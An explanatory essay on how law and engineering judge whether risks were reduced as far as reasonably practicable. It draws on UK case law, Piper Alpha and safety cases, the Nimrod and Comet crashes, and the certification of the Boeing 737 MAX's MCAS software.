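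The minister's argument is a good one for companies that keep records of their decisions, because they know their own plant and costs far better than a prosecutor does. But the rule also lets a court convict an employer when the court is unsure whether more was practicable, and almost any precaution looks cheap after an accident. Judges disagreed about whether the rule was fair. The Court of Appeal upheld it in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), which apparently settled the conflict, according to CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden*.

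The rule is hardest on a company that never looked for the hazard, because that company has no comparison of risks and costs to show the court. The rule does not help an injured worker who sues for negligence, because the worker still has to prove the case.

### Keeping up with knowledge

The test of what an employer "knows or ought to know" comes from *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) (*Stokes v GKN*). Mineral oil had soaked a factory worker's clothes every day for years, and he died of scrotal cancer. The company knew that the oil could cause this cancer but did not warn its workers or arrange regular medical examinations. Mr Justice Swanwick found the company negligent.

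He held that an employer can normally follow a general practice that has long worked without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows it to be clearly bad. Where knowledge is developing, the employer must "keep reasonably abreast of it and not be too slow to apply it". An employer that knows more than average may have to take more than the usual precautions.

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing*, the knitting factory case, the judges had to turn these principles into dates. The Court of Appeal had been much harder on the employers than the trial judge, whose decision the UK Supreme Court restored. Woods (2011), in *Case Comment*, compares the rulings:

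| Basis of liability for noise of 85 to 90 decibels | Trial judge and Supreme Court majority | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, average employer | January 1990 | January 1988 |
| Negligence, better-informed employer | January 1985 | Late 1983 |
| Factories Act 1961 | Same dates as negligence | January 1978 |

Part of the gap arose because the Court of Appeal cut the time allowed for introducing ear protection from two years to between six and nine months.

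The courts' larger disagreement, over the Factories Act, matters more for the meaning of "reasonably practicable". The Act required employers to keep workplaces safe so far as was reasonably practicable. The Court of Appeal held that a workplace that damages people's hearing is unsafe, whatever employers believed at the time. The Supreme Court majority held that both "safe" and "reasonably practicable" depend on the knowledge and standards of the day. A critic quoted in Solicitors Journal's *Safety is not an 'unchanging concept'* objected that "safe means safe" and called the majority's view absurd.

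The majority was right that employers cannot act on knowledge nobody has, but two knitting firms were better informed than the rest. According to a passage of the judgment in legalguide.ie's *Liability Issues*, the findings against those two firms rested on published material. Other firms could have read that material too, but the official code protected them. Under *Baker*, an employer can therefore keep "reasonably abreast" by following clear official guidance, even when some competitors have understood that it is too lax.

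### Piper Alpha and the safety case

Section 40 requires a company to justify its precautions only when it is prosecuted. Operators of offshore oil platforms must justify theirs before they start work, a requirement introduced because of a fire that killed 167 people.

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not gas-tight. That evening the other pump stopped. Not knowing that the valve was missing, the night shift started the first pump. Gas leaked out and exploded, and the fire burst large gas pipelines connected to the platform. As at Flixborough, the disaster began with a temporary alteration. The platform had a system of written permits meant to prevent this mistake, but Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that the operator, Occidental, had taken the absence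 of reported problems as a sign that the system worked.

Government inspectors had not noticed the failings either. Lord Cullen concluded in his 1990 report that checking platforms against detailed rules was not enough, and that each operator should have to show that it had found and controlled its own major hazards. He recommended that operators do this in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Large chemical sites on land had been required to write similar reports since 1984.

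Regulations of 1992 made the safety case compulsory offshore. The operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluate the risks and show that it would reduce them as far as was reasonably practicable. It could not run the platform until HSE accepted the case, and it had to revise the case for important changes. For dangerous pipelines, the regulations quoted by UKOPA require a document covering major hazards even earlier, before the design is complete. Safety cases have since spread to railways, military aircraft and, experimentally, AI models.

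A company can also write a safety case without properly examining the hazards. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the crash, reported in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards open, and the independent adviser had not read its reports. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with more than 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as a formality. But the danger came partly from later modifications, including the equipment for mid-air refuelling.

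Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases. He proposed making them shorter, having people who know the equipment do more of the work, and renaming them "risk cases" to discourage authors from assuming that the system is safe. Defenders of safety cases can also point out that the Nimrod's lacked the main safeguard in Lord Cullen's scheme, a separate regulator with the power to stop the operation. The Ministry of Defence operated the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and accepted it. That defence is persuasive for the Nimrod, but an outside regulator can also approve a thick document it has not properly examined. The regulator needs enough engineers who understand the system to ask why 40 percent of the hazards are still open.

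## The Comet crashes of 1954: tests that missed metal fatigue

The Nimrod that burned over Afghanistan was a military aircraft developed from the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers. Two Comets broke up in the air in 1954, killing 56 people. De Havilland had tested the Comet's cabin beyond the legal requirements and believed the results, whereas T2 and Nypro had left out tests that could have exposed the danger. The main account is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), written by Lord Cohen, a senior judge who sat with three technical assessors.

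### Pressure and metal fatigue

De Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946. Jet engines would be economical only if the aircraft was light and cruised at 35,000 feet or more, twice as high as other airliners. The air at that height is too thin to breathe, so the cabin had to be pressurised. The pressure difference between inside and outside reached 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50 percent more than was usual. Most of the skin that contained this pressure was 0.71 millimetres thick (Withey, 2019, *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*).

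Each flight stretched the Comet's skin once and then let it relax. Metal fatigue is the weakening of metal by repeated loads. A small crack starts where the stress (the force on each unit of area) is highest, often at a hole or a corner. Each new load lengthens the crack until the remaining metal breaks, so a part can fail under a load it has already carried a thousand times. The higher the stress, the fewer loads it takes to break the part. Steel can withstand repeated loads indefinitely if the stress is low enough, but aluminium alloys like the Comet's generally cannot. Parts built to the same drawings also fail after very different numbers of loads, a variation engineers call scatter.

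### De Havilland's tests

British rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent damage, and required designers to allow for twice the working pressure. De Havilland designed the Comet's cabin for two and a half times the working pressure and tested two large sections of it to twice. It loaded the front section about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, and another 2,000 times to slightly more than working pressure. The company thought a cabin that survived double pressure undamaged would never fail from fatigue in service. The Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness rules, agreed.

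Experts began to doubt this belief soon after the Comet entered service on 2 May 1952. Gusts had already broken the wings of some transport aircraft unexpectedly early, so manufacturers had started testing wings under repeated loads. In June 1953 the Board proposed testing cabins the same way, with 15,000 loads at one and a quarter times the working pressure. The extra quarter was to allow for scatter.

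De Havilland tested its front section again, applying the working pressure itself about 16,000 times until the skin cracked at the corner of a window. Including the earlier 2,000 loads, the section had survived about 18,000. The company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights over its life, and in July 1953 none had made more than about 800.

### Why the Comets flew again

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP broke up near Elba, 20 to 30 minutes after leaving Rome for London. All 35 people on board died. The airline, British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC), stopped its Comet passenger services at once and set up a committee with de Havilland and the Air Registration Board.

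The committee considered fire the most likely cause. It also looked at fatigue, mainly in the wings, where cracks had appeared during a test. It had no reason to suspect the main structure of the cabin, because de Havilland's engineers thought the 18,000 loads applied in the 1953 cabin test had removed any doubt about it. Without that test, the committee might have examined the cabin more closely.

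BOAC modified the aircraft to deal with every cause the committee could think of. The Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, told the minister that nobody had found the cause and that it could not exclude a link with a Comet that had broken up in a storm near Calcutta in May 1953, killing 43 people. It still recommended a return to service because "everything humanly possible has been done". Flights resumed on 23 March, before the Navy had raised the front of the cabin from the seabed. Sixteen days later, G-ALYY crashed near Naples on its way from Rome to Cairo, and all 21 people on board died.

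Cohen blamed nobody for this decision. He pointed out that no country normally grounded a whole type of aircraft after one unexplained accident, and he accepted an Indian court's finding that the storm explained the Calcutta crash. But the Air Safety Board had been unsure about Calcutta, and the modifications did not protect against a cause the committee had wrongly ruled out. Waiting for the wreckage would have protected passengers, though it could have grounded the fleet for months, since the piece that established the cause came up only in August.

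### The water tank at Farnborough

After the Naples crash, the government withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness and asked the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, a state research laboratory, to investigate. Its director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided on 18 April to test a whole cabin.

Engineers put the cabin of another Comet, G-ALYU, in a tank and filled both with water. They pumped extra water into the cabin to simulate the pressure of a flight, and bent the wings to simulate gusts. If they had used air, a failure would have been like a 500-pound bomb going off, and would probably have destroyed the evidence. About every thousand simulated flights, they raised the pressure to a third above normal.

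G-ALYU had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, the cabin split, starting from the corner of a window. Withey says the engineers could simulate a flight in five minutes. At that rate, the test needed about 153 hours of pumping, less than a week.

In August an Italian fishing boat brought up a piece of G-ALYP's cabin roof. It had signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of a window that covered a radio aerial. Cohen concluded that fatigue had burst the cabin. He could not be certain about the Naples aircraft, because most of it lay too deep to recover.

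| Cabin | Highest earlier pressure, as a multiple of working pressure | Loads or flights before it failed |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front test section | 2 | About 18,000 |
| G-ALYU, in the tank | 1⅓ | About 3,060 |
| G-ALYP, near Elba | 1⅓ | 1,290 |
| G-ALYY, near Naples | 1⅓ | 900 (cause not proved) |

The differences between the three aircraft are not surprising. Experience suggested that among identical, highly stressed structures, the longest-lived could last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived. The result for the test section needed another explanation.

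### How the strength test spoiled the fatigue test

De Havilland had calculated an average stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch over two or three inches of skin near the window corners. Measurements at Farnborough showed about 43,000 at the very edge of the window. De Havilland objected that its test section had survived double pressure, which by Farnborough's figure would have produced a stress of 86,000, well above the 65,000 at which the alloy breaks.

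The strength test had permanently stretched the metal at the corners without breaking it. When the pressure came off, the skin around it sprang back and squeezed the stretched metal. Later loads had to overcome this squeeze first, so the corners of the test section were under less stress than those of a new cabin, and the section lasted longer. The Comets in service had never been near double their working pressure. G-ALYP had passed a test at one and a third times its working pressure only two months before it broke up, so passing a single overload test is little evidence of how much life a cabin has left.

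The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls the reuse of the section the "significant misstep". Cohen was more cautious, calling the stretching at least a partial explanation. The test section had a stiff wall at its open end, close to the critical windows, which may have changed the stresses around them. It was also only one specimen, and may have been unusually durable.

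### Could de Havilland have known?

Cohen found that no one's negligence had caused the Elba accident and that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice in designing the cabin. The 1953 test was harder to defend, because the company's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, said he had known that the earlier overloading might lengthen the section's life but had thought the margin large enough anyway. Cohen considered this reasonable "in the then state of knowledge", wording similar to that of a defence in later European product liability law.

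There is a good case for Cohen's view. Engineers mostly dealt with parts that failed after many thousands or millions of loads, and had little experience of failures after one or two thousand. In *Learning from past mistakes*, a letters page of the Institution of Mechanical Engineers, a former junior member of the Farnborough team writes that nobody understood this kind of fatigue at the time. *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I* (Withey, 1997) estimates that the flaw that started the crack in G-ALYP was about a tenth of a millimetre in size. Withey argues in his later lecture that the science of the early 1950s could not explain how such flaws interacted with the stress in the skin. Using a 1963 formula for crack growth, he calculates that G-ALYP should have lasted 1,272 flights, only 18 fewer than it made.

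That calculation is impressive, but it relies on crack measurements from the tank tests after the crashes. De Havilland also did not need to predict the cabin's life from theory if it could measure it by experiment, just as Nypro did not need to calculate when its bypass would burst. The Farnborough test needed a large tank, pumps and a cabin that nobody had overloaded, all available in 1953.

Fatigue itself was also familiar to engineers, who had studied it for about a century. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that the government's lawyer opened the inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that metal fatigue will bring down an airliner. Cohen's assessors wrote that the principles of designing against fatigue were simple and widely known. One was to test several specimens, because fatigue life varies from one to the next. Since 1948, British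 rules had also required that the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure be "extremely remote", which regulators later defined numerically.

The margin Harper relied on was smaller than it looked. If the test section was the most durable of its kind and scatter was nine to one, the weakest Comet would last only 18,000 ÷ 9 = 2,000 flights. That was two and a half times as many as any Comet had flown by July 1953, and about one and a half times as many as G-ALYP had flown when it crashed. If the overloading had lengthened the test section's life by that much, there would have been no margin left. Harper could reply that scatter of nine to one is typical of highly stressed metal and that he believed the stress was low, but the test was supposed to check that belief.

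Cohen's finding is convincing for the original design but much less so for the 1953 test. In May 1952 de Havilland shared a mistaken belief with its regulator and most experts, much as the anaesthetist in *Roe* shared his profession's ignorance of invisible cracks. By the summer of 1953 the company knew that pressure cabins might need a fatigue test and that its only specimen might overstate the cabin's fatigue life. A new test section would have cost less than an aircraft and would probably have failed long before 16,000 loads.

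### Testing whole aircraft and designing for cracks

The Air Registration Board decided to require two airframes of certain new aircraft types, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. The minister accepted all of Cohen's recommendations and, according to Hansard (1955), told Parliament that pressurised aircraft would generally need a tank test before certification. A British rule of July 1956 addressed de Havilland's mistake by requiring a fatigue test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". The Comet returned to airline service in 1958 with a redesigned cabin, a few weeks before the Boeing 707 began flying the Atlantic.

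Manufacturers also changed how they designed aircraft. *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity* (Wanhill, Molent and Barter, 2016) describes the older approach, safe-life, as designing a structure to last a set time without significant cracks. Its safety depends on the predicted life being right. Under the fail-safe approach, which airliner manufacturers adopted in the late 1950s, the structure must also survive a crack large enough for an inspector to find easily. If one part breaks, others carry its load. The Comet lacked the straps needed to stop a crack running from frame to frame.

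Fail-safe design gives some protection against undiscovered hazards because engineers using it assume that their tests and calculations may be wrong. It did not end fatigue accidents. In 1988 an 18-foot length of a Boeing 737's fuselage tore off in flight after many small cracks joined up. American rules now require manufacturers to show that an aircraft stays safe with the damage that could develop between inspections. Wanhill and colleagues report that regulators used to exempt some new designs from full-scale fatigue tests if they resembled older ones, but no longer do.

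### Investigators who publish what they find

The committee that cleared the Comet after Elba consisted of its operator, its manufacturer and the body that had certified it, all of which had reason to trust the aircraft. Farnborough's engineers had advised de Havilland on the wings but knew almost nothing about the cabin's design, and they were willing to test the cabin again. The Italian authorities handed the Elba investigation over to Britain, and Hansard (1954) records that Italy appointed two representatives to attend both inquiries. South Africa, whose national airline had been flying G-ALYY, also appointed two.

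Cohen's report let competitors learn from de Havilland's mistake without having accidents of their own. Farnborough went on testing other Comet cabins, and *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows* (Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris, 1962) presented more results. The aviation consultancy Aerossurance says in *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* that de Havilland also shared what it had learned with organisations in Britain and abroad.

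Publishing a lesson does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. In March and April 1958, three years after Cohen reported, the U.S. Air Force lost four B-47 bombers to fatigue. It had tested only their strength under steady loads before accepting them. Full-scale fatigue tests began after the crashes.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now sets the international rules for investigating accidents. The investigating authority must be independent, the countries of the operator and manufacturer may send representatives, and the final report must be public. An investigation's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, so investigators do not decide who was negligent, which Cohen had to do. Engineers may speak more freely as a result, and courts can still decide claims for damages. But Cohen's inquiry was also considering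 whether Harper's company was to blame, and Harper still explained why he had trusted an overloaded test section.

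## The Boeing 737 MAX crashes: a safety analysis that rested on an assumption about pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing all 346 people on board. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta with 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, carrying 157, crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

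Boeing relied on an assumption about pilots, much as de Havilland had relied on a misleading test of the Comet's cabin. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognize the fault and correct it within seconds, although one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds. Much of the evidence comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The staff judge Boeing harshly, but they quote at length from the company's emails and test records.

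### One in a billion

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its systems are safe enough. The main rule is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The manufacturer lists the ways each system could fail, classes each failure by its effect, and shows that the worst failures are also the rarest. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to comply with the rule, sets these limits:

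| Class of failure | Effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

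A catastrophic failure must be "extremely improbable", which means that nobody expects it to happen in the whole working life of every aircraft of that type. One aircraft flying without a break would need about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours, so no manufacturer can prove such a figure with test flights. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If either of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, the chance of both failing in the same hour is

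0.00001 × 0.00001 = 1 in 10 billion

A single part almost never has a chance of failure as low as one in a billion, so the rule also forbids any design in which one failure can cause a catastrophe.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to the 1960s, when British regulators were writing standards for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. A new aircraft's systems should therefore cause no more than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible failure to check that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

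(1 in 1,000,000) × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The tenth was a rough estimate, and the hundred was assumed for convenience. An aircraft with 500 such failures, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the intended accident rate. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record. It also warns manufacturers that a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience shows the failure can happen.

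When the FAA certified the 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, the agency's 1988 circular *AC 25.1309-1A* was in force. It told manufacturers to assume that any single part could fail during a flight, "regardless of its probability", and to make sure that the aircraft could still fly and land safely. Whether it can may depend on how the pilots respond to the failure.

### What MCAS did

The MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than the previous 737's and tended to lift the nose when the wing was already meeting the air at a steep angle, known as a high angle of attack. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing corrected the tendency partly with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS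 tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabilizer again.

The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched sides from flight to flight. The sensors stick out, so birds and boarding bridges can hit them. The House committee cites a Bloomberg analysis that found at least 140 cases of sensor damage on American aircraft since the early 1990s.

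Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and let it move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

That limit applied to each activation, and MCAS could activate any number of times. If a crew reversed 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabilizer would be 5 degrees out of position after ten activations. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor first and the repeated commands second among the safety issues it had reviewed before letting the MAX fly again.

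Boeing had already built a version of MCAS without these weaknesses. On the KC-46, a refuelling tanker for the U.S. Air Force, the system used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had less power to push the nose down. Pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column. Boeing therefore cannot easily argue that a safer design was beyond the state of the art in 2016.

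### The flights

The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed a day earlier. A mechanic had just fitted a used sensor that read about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS began pushing the nose down on the next flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut the power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings to the maintenance staff but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know that using them had saved the aircraft.

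On the following flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The pilots reversed each movement except the last few, which they only partly corrected.

In Ethiopia, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right sensor's. The crew did cut the power to the motor, but the stabilizer was already out of position, and they had to keep pulling on their controls to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight recorder registered the stabilizer moving under electric power, which suggests that the crew had turned the power back on. MCAS then activated again.

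A manufacturer has to expect some mistakes by pilots and mechanics, so such mistakes would not excuse the design. Some commentators blamed the pilots or the airlines' maintenance, and Lion Air did have a poor safety record, but both captains had flown 737s for more than 5,000 hours.

### Why Boeing thought one sensor was enough

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as major, two classes below catastrophic. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains how the company arrived at that classification. The NTSB took part in the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations under the Annex 13 rules.

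Boeing reasoned that an unwanted activation would look to pilots like a runaway stabilizer, a fault in which the stabilizer's motor keeps turning without a command. Pilots memorize a procedure for this fault. Boeing assumed that they would notice the moving trim wheel or the heavier controls, correct the movement at once, and cut power to the motor if it continued. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions and put the expected reaction time at about four seconds.

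The classification lowered the required reliability by a factor of 10,000. It also meant that the rule against a single failure causing a catastrophe did not seem to apply, because a crew that responded promptly would prevent one. In effect, the pilots served as the second safeguard in place of an additional sensor.

A short calculation shows how reliable they had to be. Suppose the sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours, the most the rule allows for a major failure. To keep crashes down to one in a billion hours, no more than

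0.000000001 ÷ 0.00001 = 1 crew in 10,000

could fail to respond in time. A few test pilots in a simulator cannot establish that. The FAA itself does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so safety analysts generally treat an expected action as something the crew either will or will not do.

Boeing's simulator tests also left out most of what made the failure confusing. The engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have and watched how pilots reacted, but they did not simulate the broken sensor. On the real flights, that sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The crews had to diagnose several possible faults at once, using different checklists. The NTSB found that on all three flights, including the one that landed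 safely, the pilots did not react as Boeing had assumed.

The FAA shared the assumption, much as Britain's Air Registration Board had shared de Havilland's belief about pressure tests. An international panel of aviation regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, looked for research behind the FAA's guidance on reaction times and found none. In a negligence case Boeing could point to that guidance, as the knitting firms did in *Baker*, but the defence is weaker for a company that knows more than the guidance reflects, and Boeing had its own test results.

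### What Boeing's files contained

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. He found the result "catastrophic" because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. From 2015 to 2018 Boeing's engineers repeated this finding in at least six internal documents on the requirements for MCAS. The documents also recorded a typical reaction time of about four seconds, so Boeing had some support for its assumption about pilots. But the test had shown that a slower response could be catastrophic, even before Boeing redesigned MCAS to be more powerful.

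Boeing did not give these documents to the FAA. It told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that no rule required it to. The committee agreed that no rule did, but called the omission inexcusable.

Boeing's engineers also raised the two weaknesses that later caused the crashes. In December 2015 one of them asked by email, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". The aircraft still went into service with a single sensor feeding MCAS.

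In June 2016 a test pilot found MCAS working against him as he tried to adjust the stabilizer. The engineer who had asked about the sensor now asked what would happen if it gave a false reading. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue and was told that it probably was not, except that pilots fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning with the stabilizer far out of position, as later happened to the Lion Air crew. A review meeting on 22 June concluded that there was no need to redesign the system to deal with false readings.

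Boeing says that a group of technical experts and pilots considered the problem and decided that crews could manage it with familiar techniques. The engineers' questions identified the faulty part, the repeated activations and the way a crew could lose control. That makes them more than lucky guesses, even though engineers on a large project ask thousands of questions and it is easy, after an accident, to find the few that predicted it. Boeing had also found in 2012 that a slow reaction could be fatal.

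Boeing had not put the facts about MCAS together. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer for the MAX, approved the more powerful version in March 2016. He told the committee he had not known that the system relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond to it. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, although he supervised none of them.

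After the redesign, Boeing had pilots try MCAS in a simulator again and kept the classification as major, according to the NTSB. But Boeing acknowledged to the FAA in December 2018 that it had not repeated its analyses of the effects of single and multiple failures. Nypro made a similar omission at Flixborough, where engineers changed part of a plant without checking whether the old calculations still applied.

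### What pilots did not know

The assumption about pilots would have been more plausible if they had known about MCAS, but most MAX pilots had never heard of it. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner knew.

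Boeing had a financial reason to keep the differences from the previous 737 small. In its contract with Southwest Airlines, it promised a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. Minutes of a 2013 meeting recorded the concern that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system.

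The pilots also lacked a warning that Boeing had promised them. An alert was supposed to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which left more than 80 percent of the fleet without a working alert. Boeing discovered the problem in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It did not tell the airlines until after the first crash, and the manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, and nobody has shown that it would have saved either flight.

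### The estimate after the first crash

Boeing and the FAA knew within days of the Lion Air crash that a false sensor reading could cause the plane to push its nose down, whereas the investigators of the first Comet crash did not know its cause when passenger flights resumed. In early November 2018, Boeing and the FAA sent pilots instructions for dealing with the problem. Neither mentioned MCAS by name, and the FAA had deleted the name from a draft. Boeing described MCAS to the airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

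In December the FAA estimated that, if Boeing did not fix the software, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and said repeatedly that it did not have the data to justify grounding the aircraft.

Suppose the fleet would eventually fly 300 million hours, for example 4,000 aircraft flying 75,000 hours each. At one crash in a billion hours, the expected number of crashes from this cause would be 0.3, so the estimate of 15 was 50 times the limit. Over a few months, though, the same rate looks much less alarming. If about 250 aircraft were flying 3,000 hours a year each, they would fly some 270,000 hours in the 132 days between the two crashes. The chance of another crash in that time would be

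270,000 × 15 ÷ 300,000,000 = 0.0135, or about 1 in 75

This may be why continuing to fly seemed tolerable while Boeing prepared a fix. But a 1 in 75 risk of killing everyone on an airliner is very high by the standards of section 25.1309, and the estimate was probably too low. At a rate of 15 crashes in 300 million hours, the first crash would be expected after about 20 million hours. The MAX had been in service for only 17 months, and even 250 aircraft in service throughout that period would have flown just over one million hours. One early crash could be bad luck, but it should have made the FAA doubt its estimate.

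The FAA also had little reason to rely on the new instructions, because it had not shown that crews facing several alarms at once would follow them in time. The Ethiopian crew turned off the motor and still crashed. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. Nine months later, the FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

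### How Boeing certified its own work

The FAA does not have enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. Some Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, examine designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The FAA has good reasons to delegate. Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any outside inspector could, and a regulator that did everything itself might do much of it badly. The FAA can also keep the most dangerous items for its own staff, and at first it did keep two safety analyses that covered MCAS. But it handed approval of one to Boeing in December 2016 and of the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the aircraft.

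Delegation works only if the FAA knows which items are dangerous, and it relies mostly on the manufacturer for that information. Boeing told the FAA about MCAS and says it disclosed the system's extension to low speeds several times. But the information went to different offices, and Boeing did not update some of the certification documents. FAA staff wrote 88 papers on special issues raised by the MAX, none of them about MCAS. The international panel thought the staff would probably have written one about MCAS if they had fully understood the system.

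The representatives also face a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four representatives knew about the slow reaction in the simulator, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. The engineer who asked about the single sensor, also a representative, raised his doubts inside Boeing but not with the FAA.

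After the Lion Air crash, the FAA reviewed how Boeing had presented MCAS. In a draft report, it found gaps in the information but no violation of its rules. The committee concluded that the rules were defective because such an aircraft could satisfy them. Boeing could cite the FAA's finding of no violation in its defence, though following the rules does not usually settle whether a company was negligent.

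### The revised rule

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The most important was that manufacturers who assume pilots will respond promptly should consider every alert the failure could set off, and should change the design, procedures or training where crews might respond differently. Congress passed a law on aircraft certification in 2020, and the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) later amended section 25.1309. The rule itself now forbids catastrophic failures caused by a single fault.

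Under the new circular, a manufacturer whose analysis relies on the crew should verify that the expected warning appears, that pilots will recognize it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. If they might not, the manufacturer should consider what would happen and change the task or the system. The first check could have exposed the missing alert on the MAX, and the others would have required Boeing to address the ten seconds its test pilot took to respond.

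The circular still leaves much to judgment. Once specialists agree that a warning is recognizable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may again assume that the crew will respond correctly. The specialists should use simulators in complicated cases, but simulator tests will help only if they include the confusing alerts that Boeing left out.

### Admissions, verdicts and a dismissed prosecution

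The criminal case against Boeing concerned what it told the FAA, not whether MCAS was carelessly designed. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to suspend the prosecution for three years. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training officials about how MCAS worked at low speed. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, made up of a $243.6 million fine, $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families.

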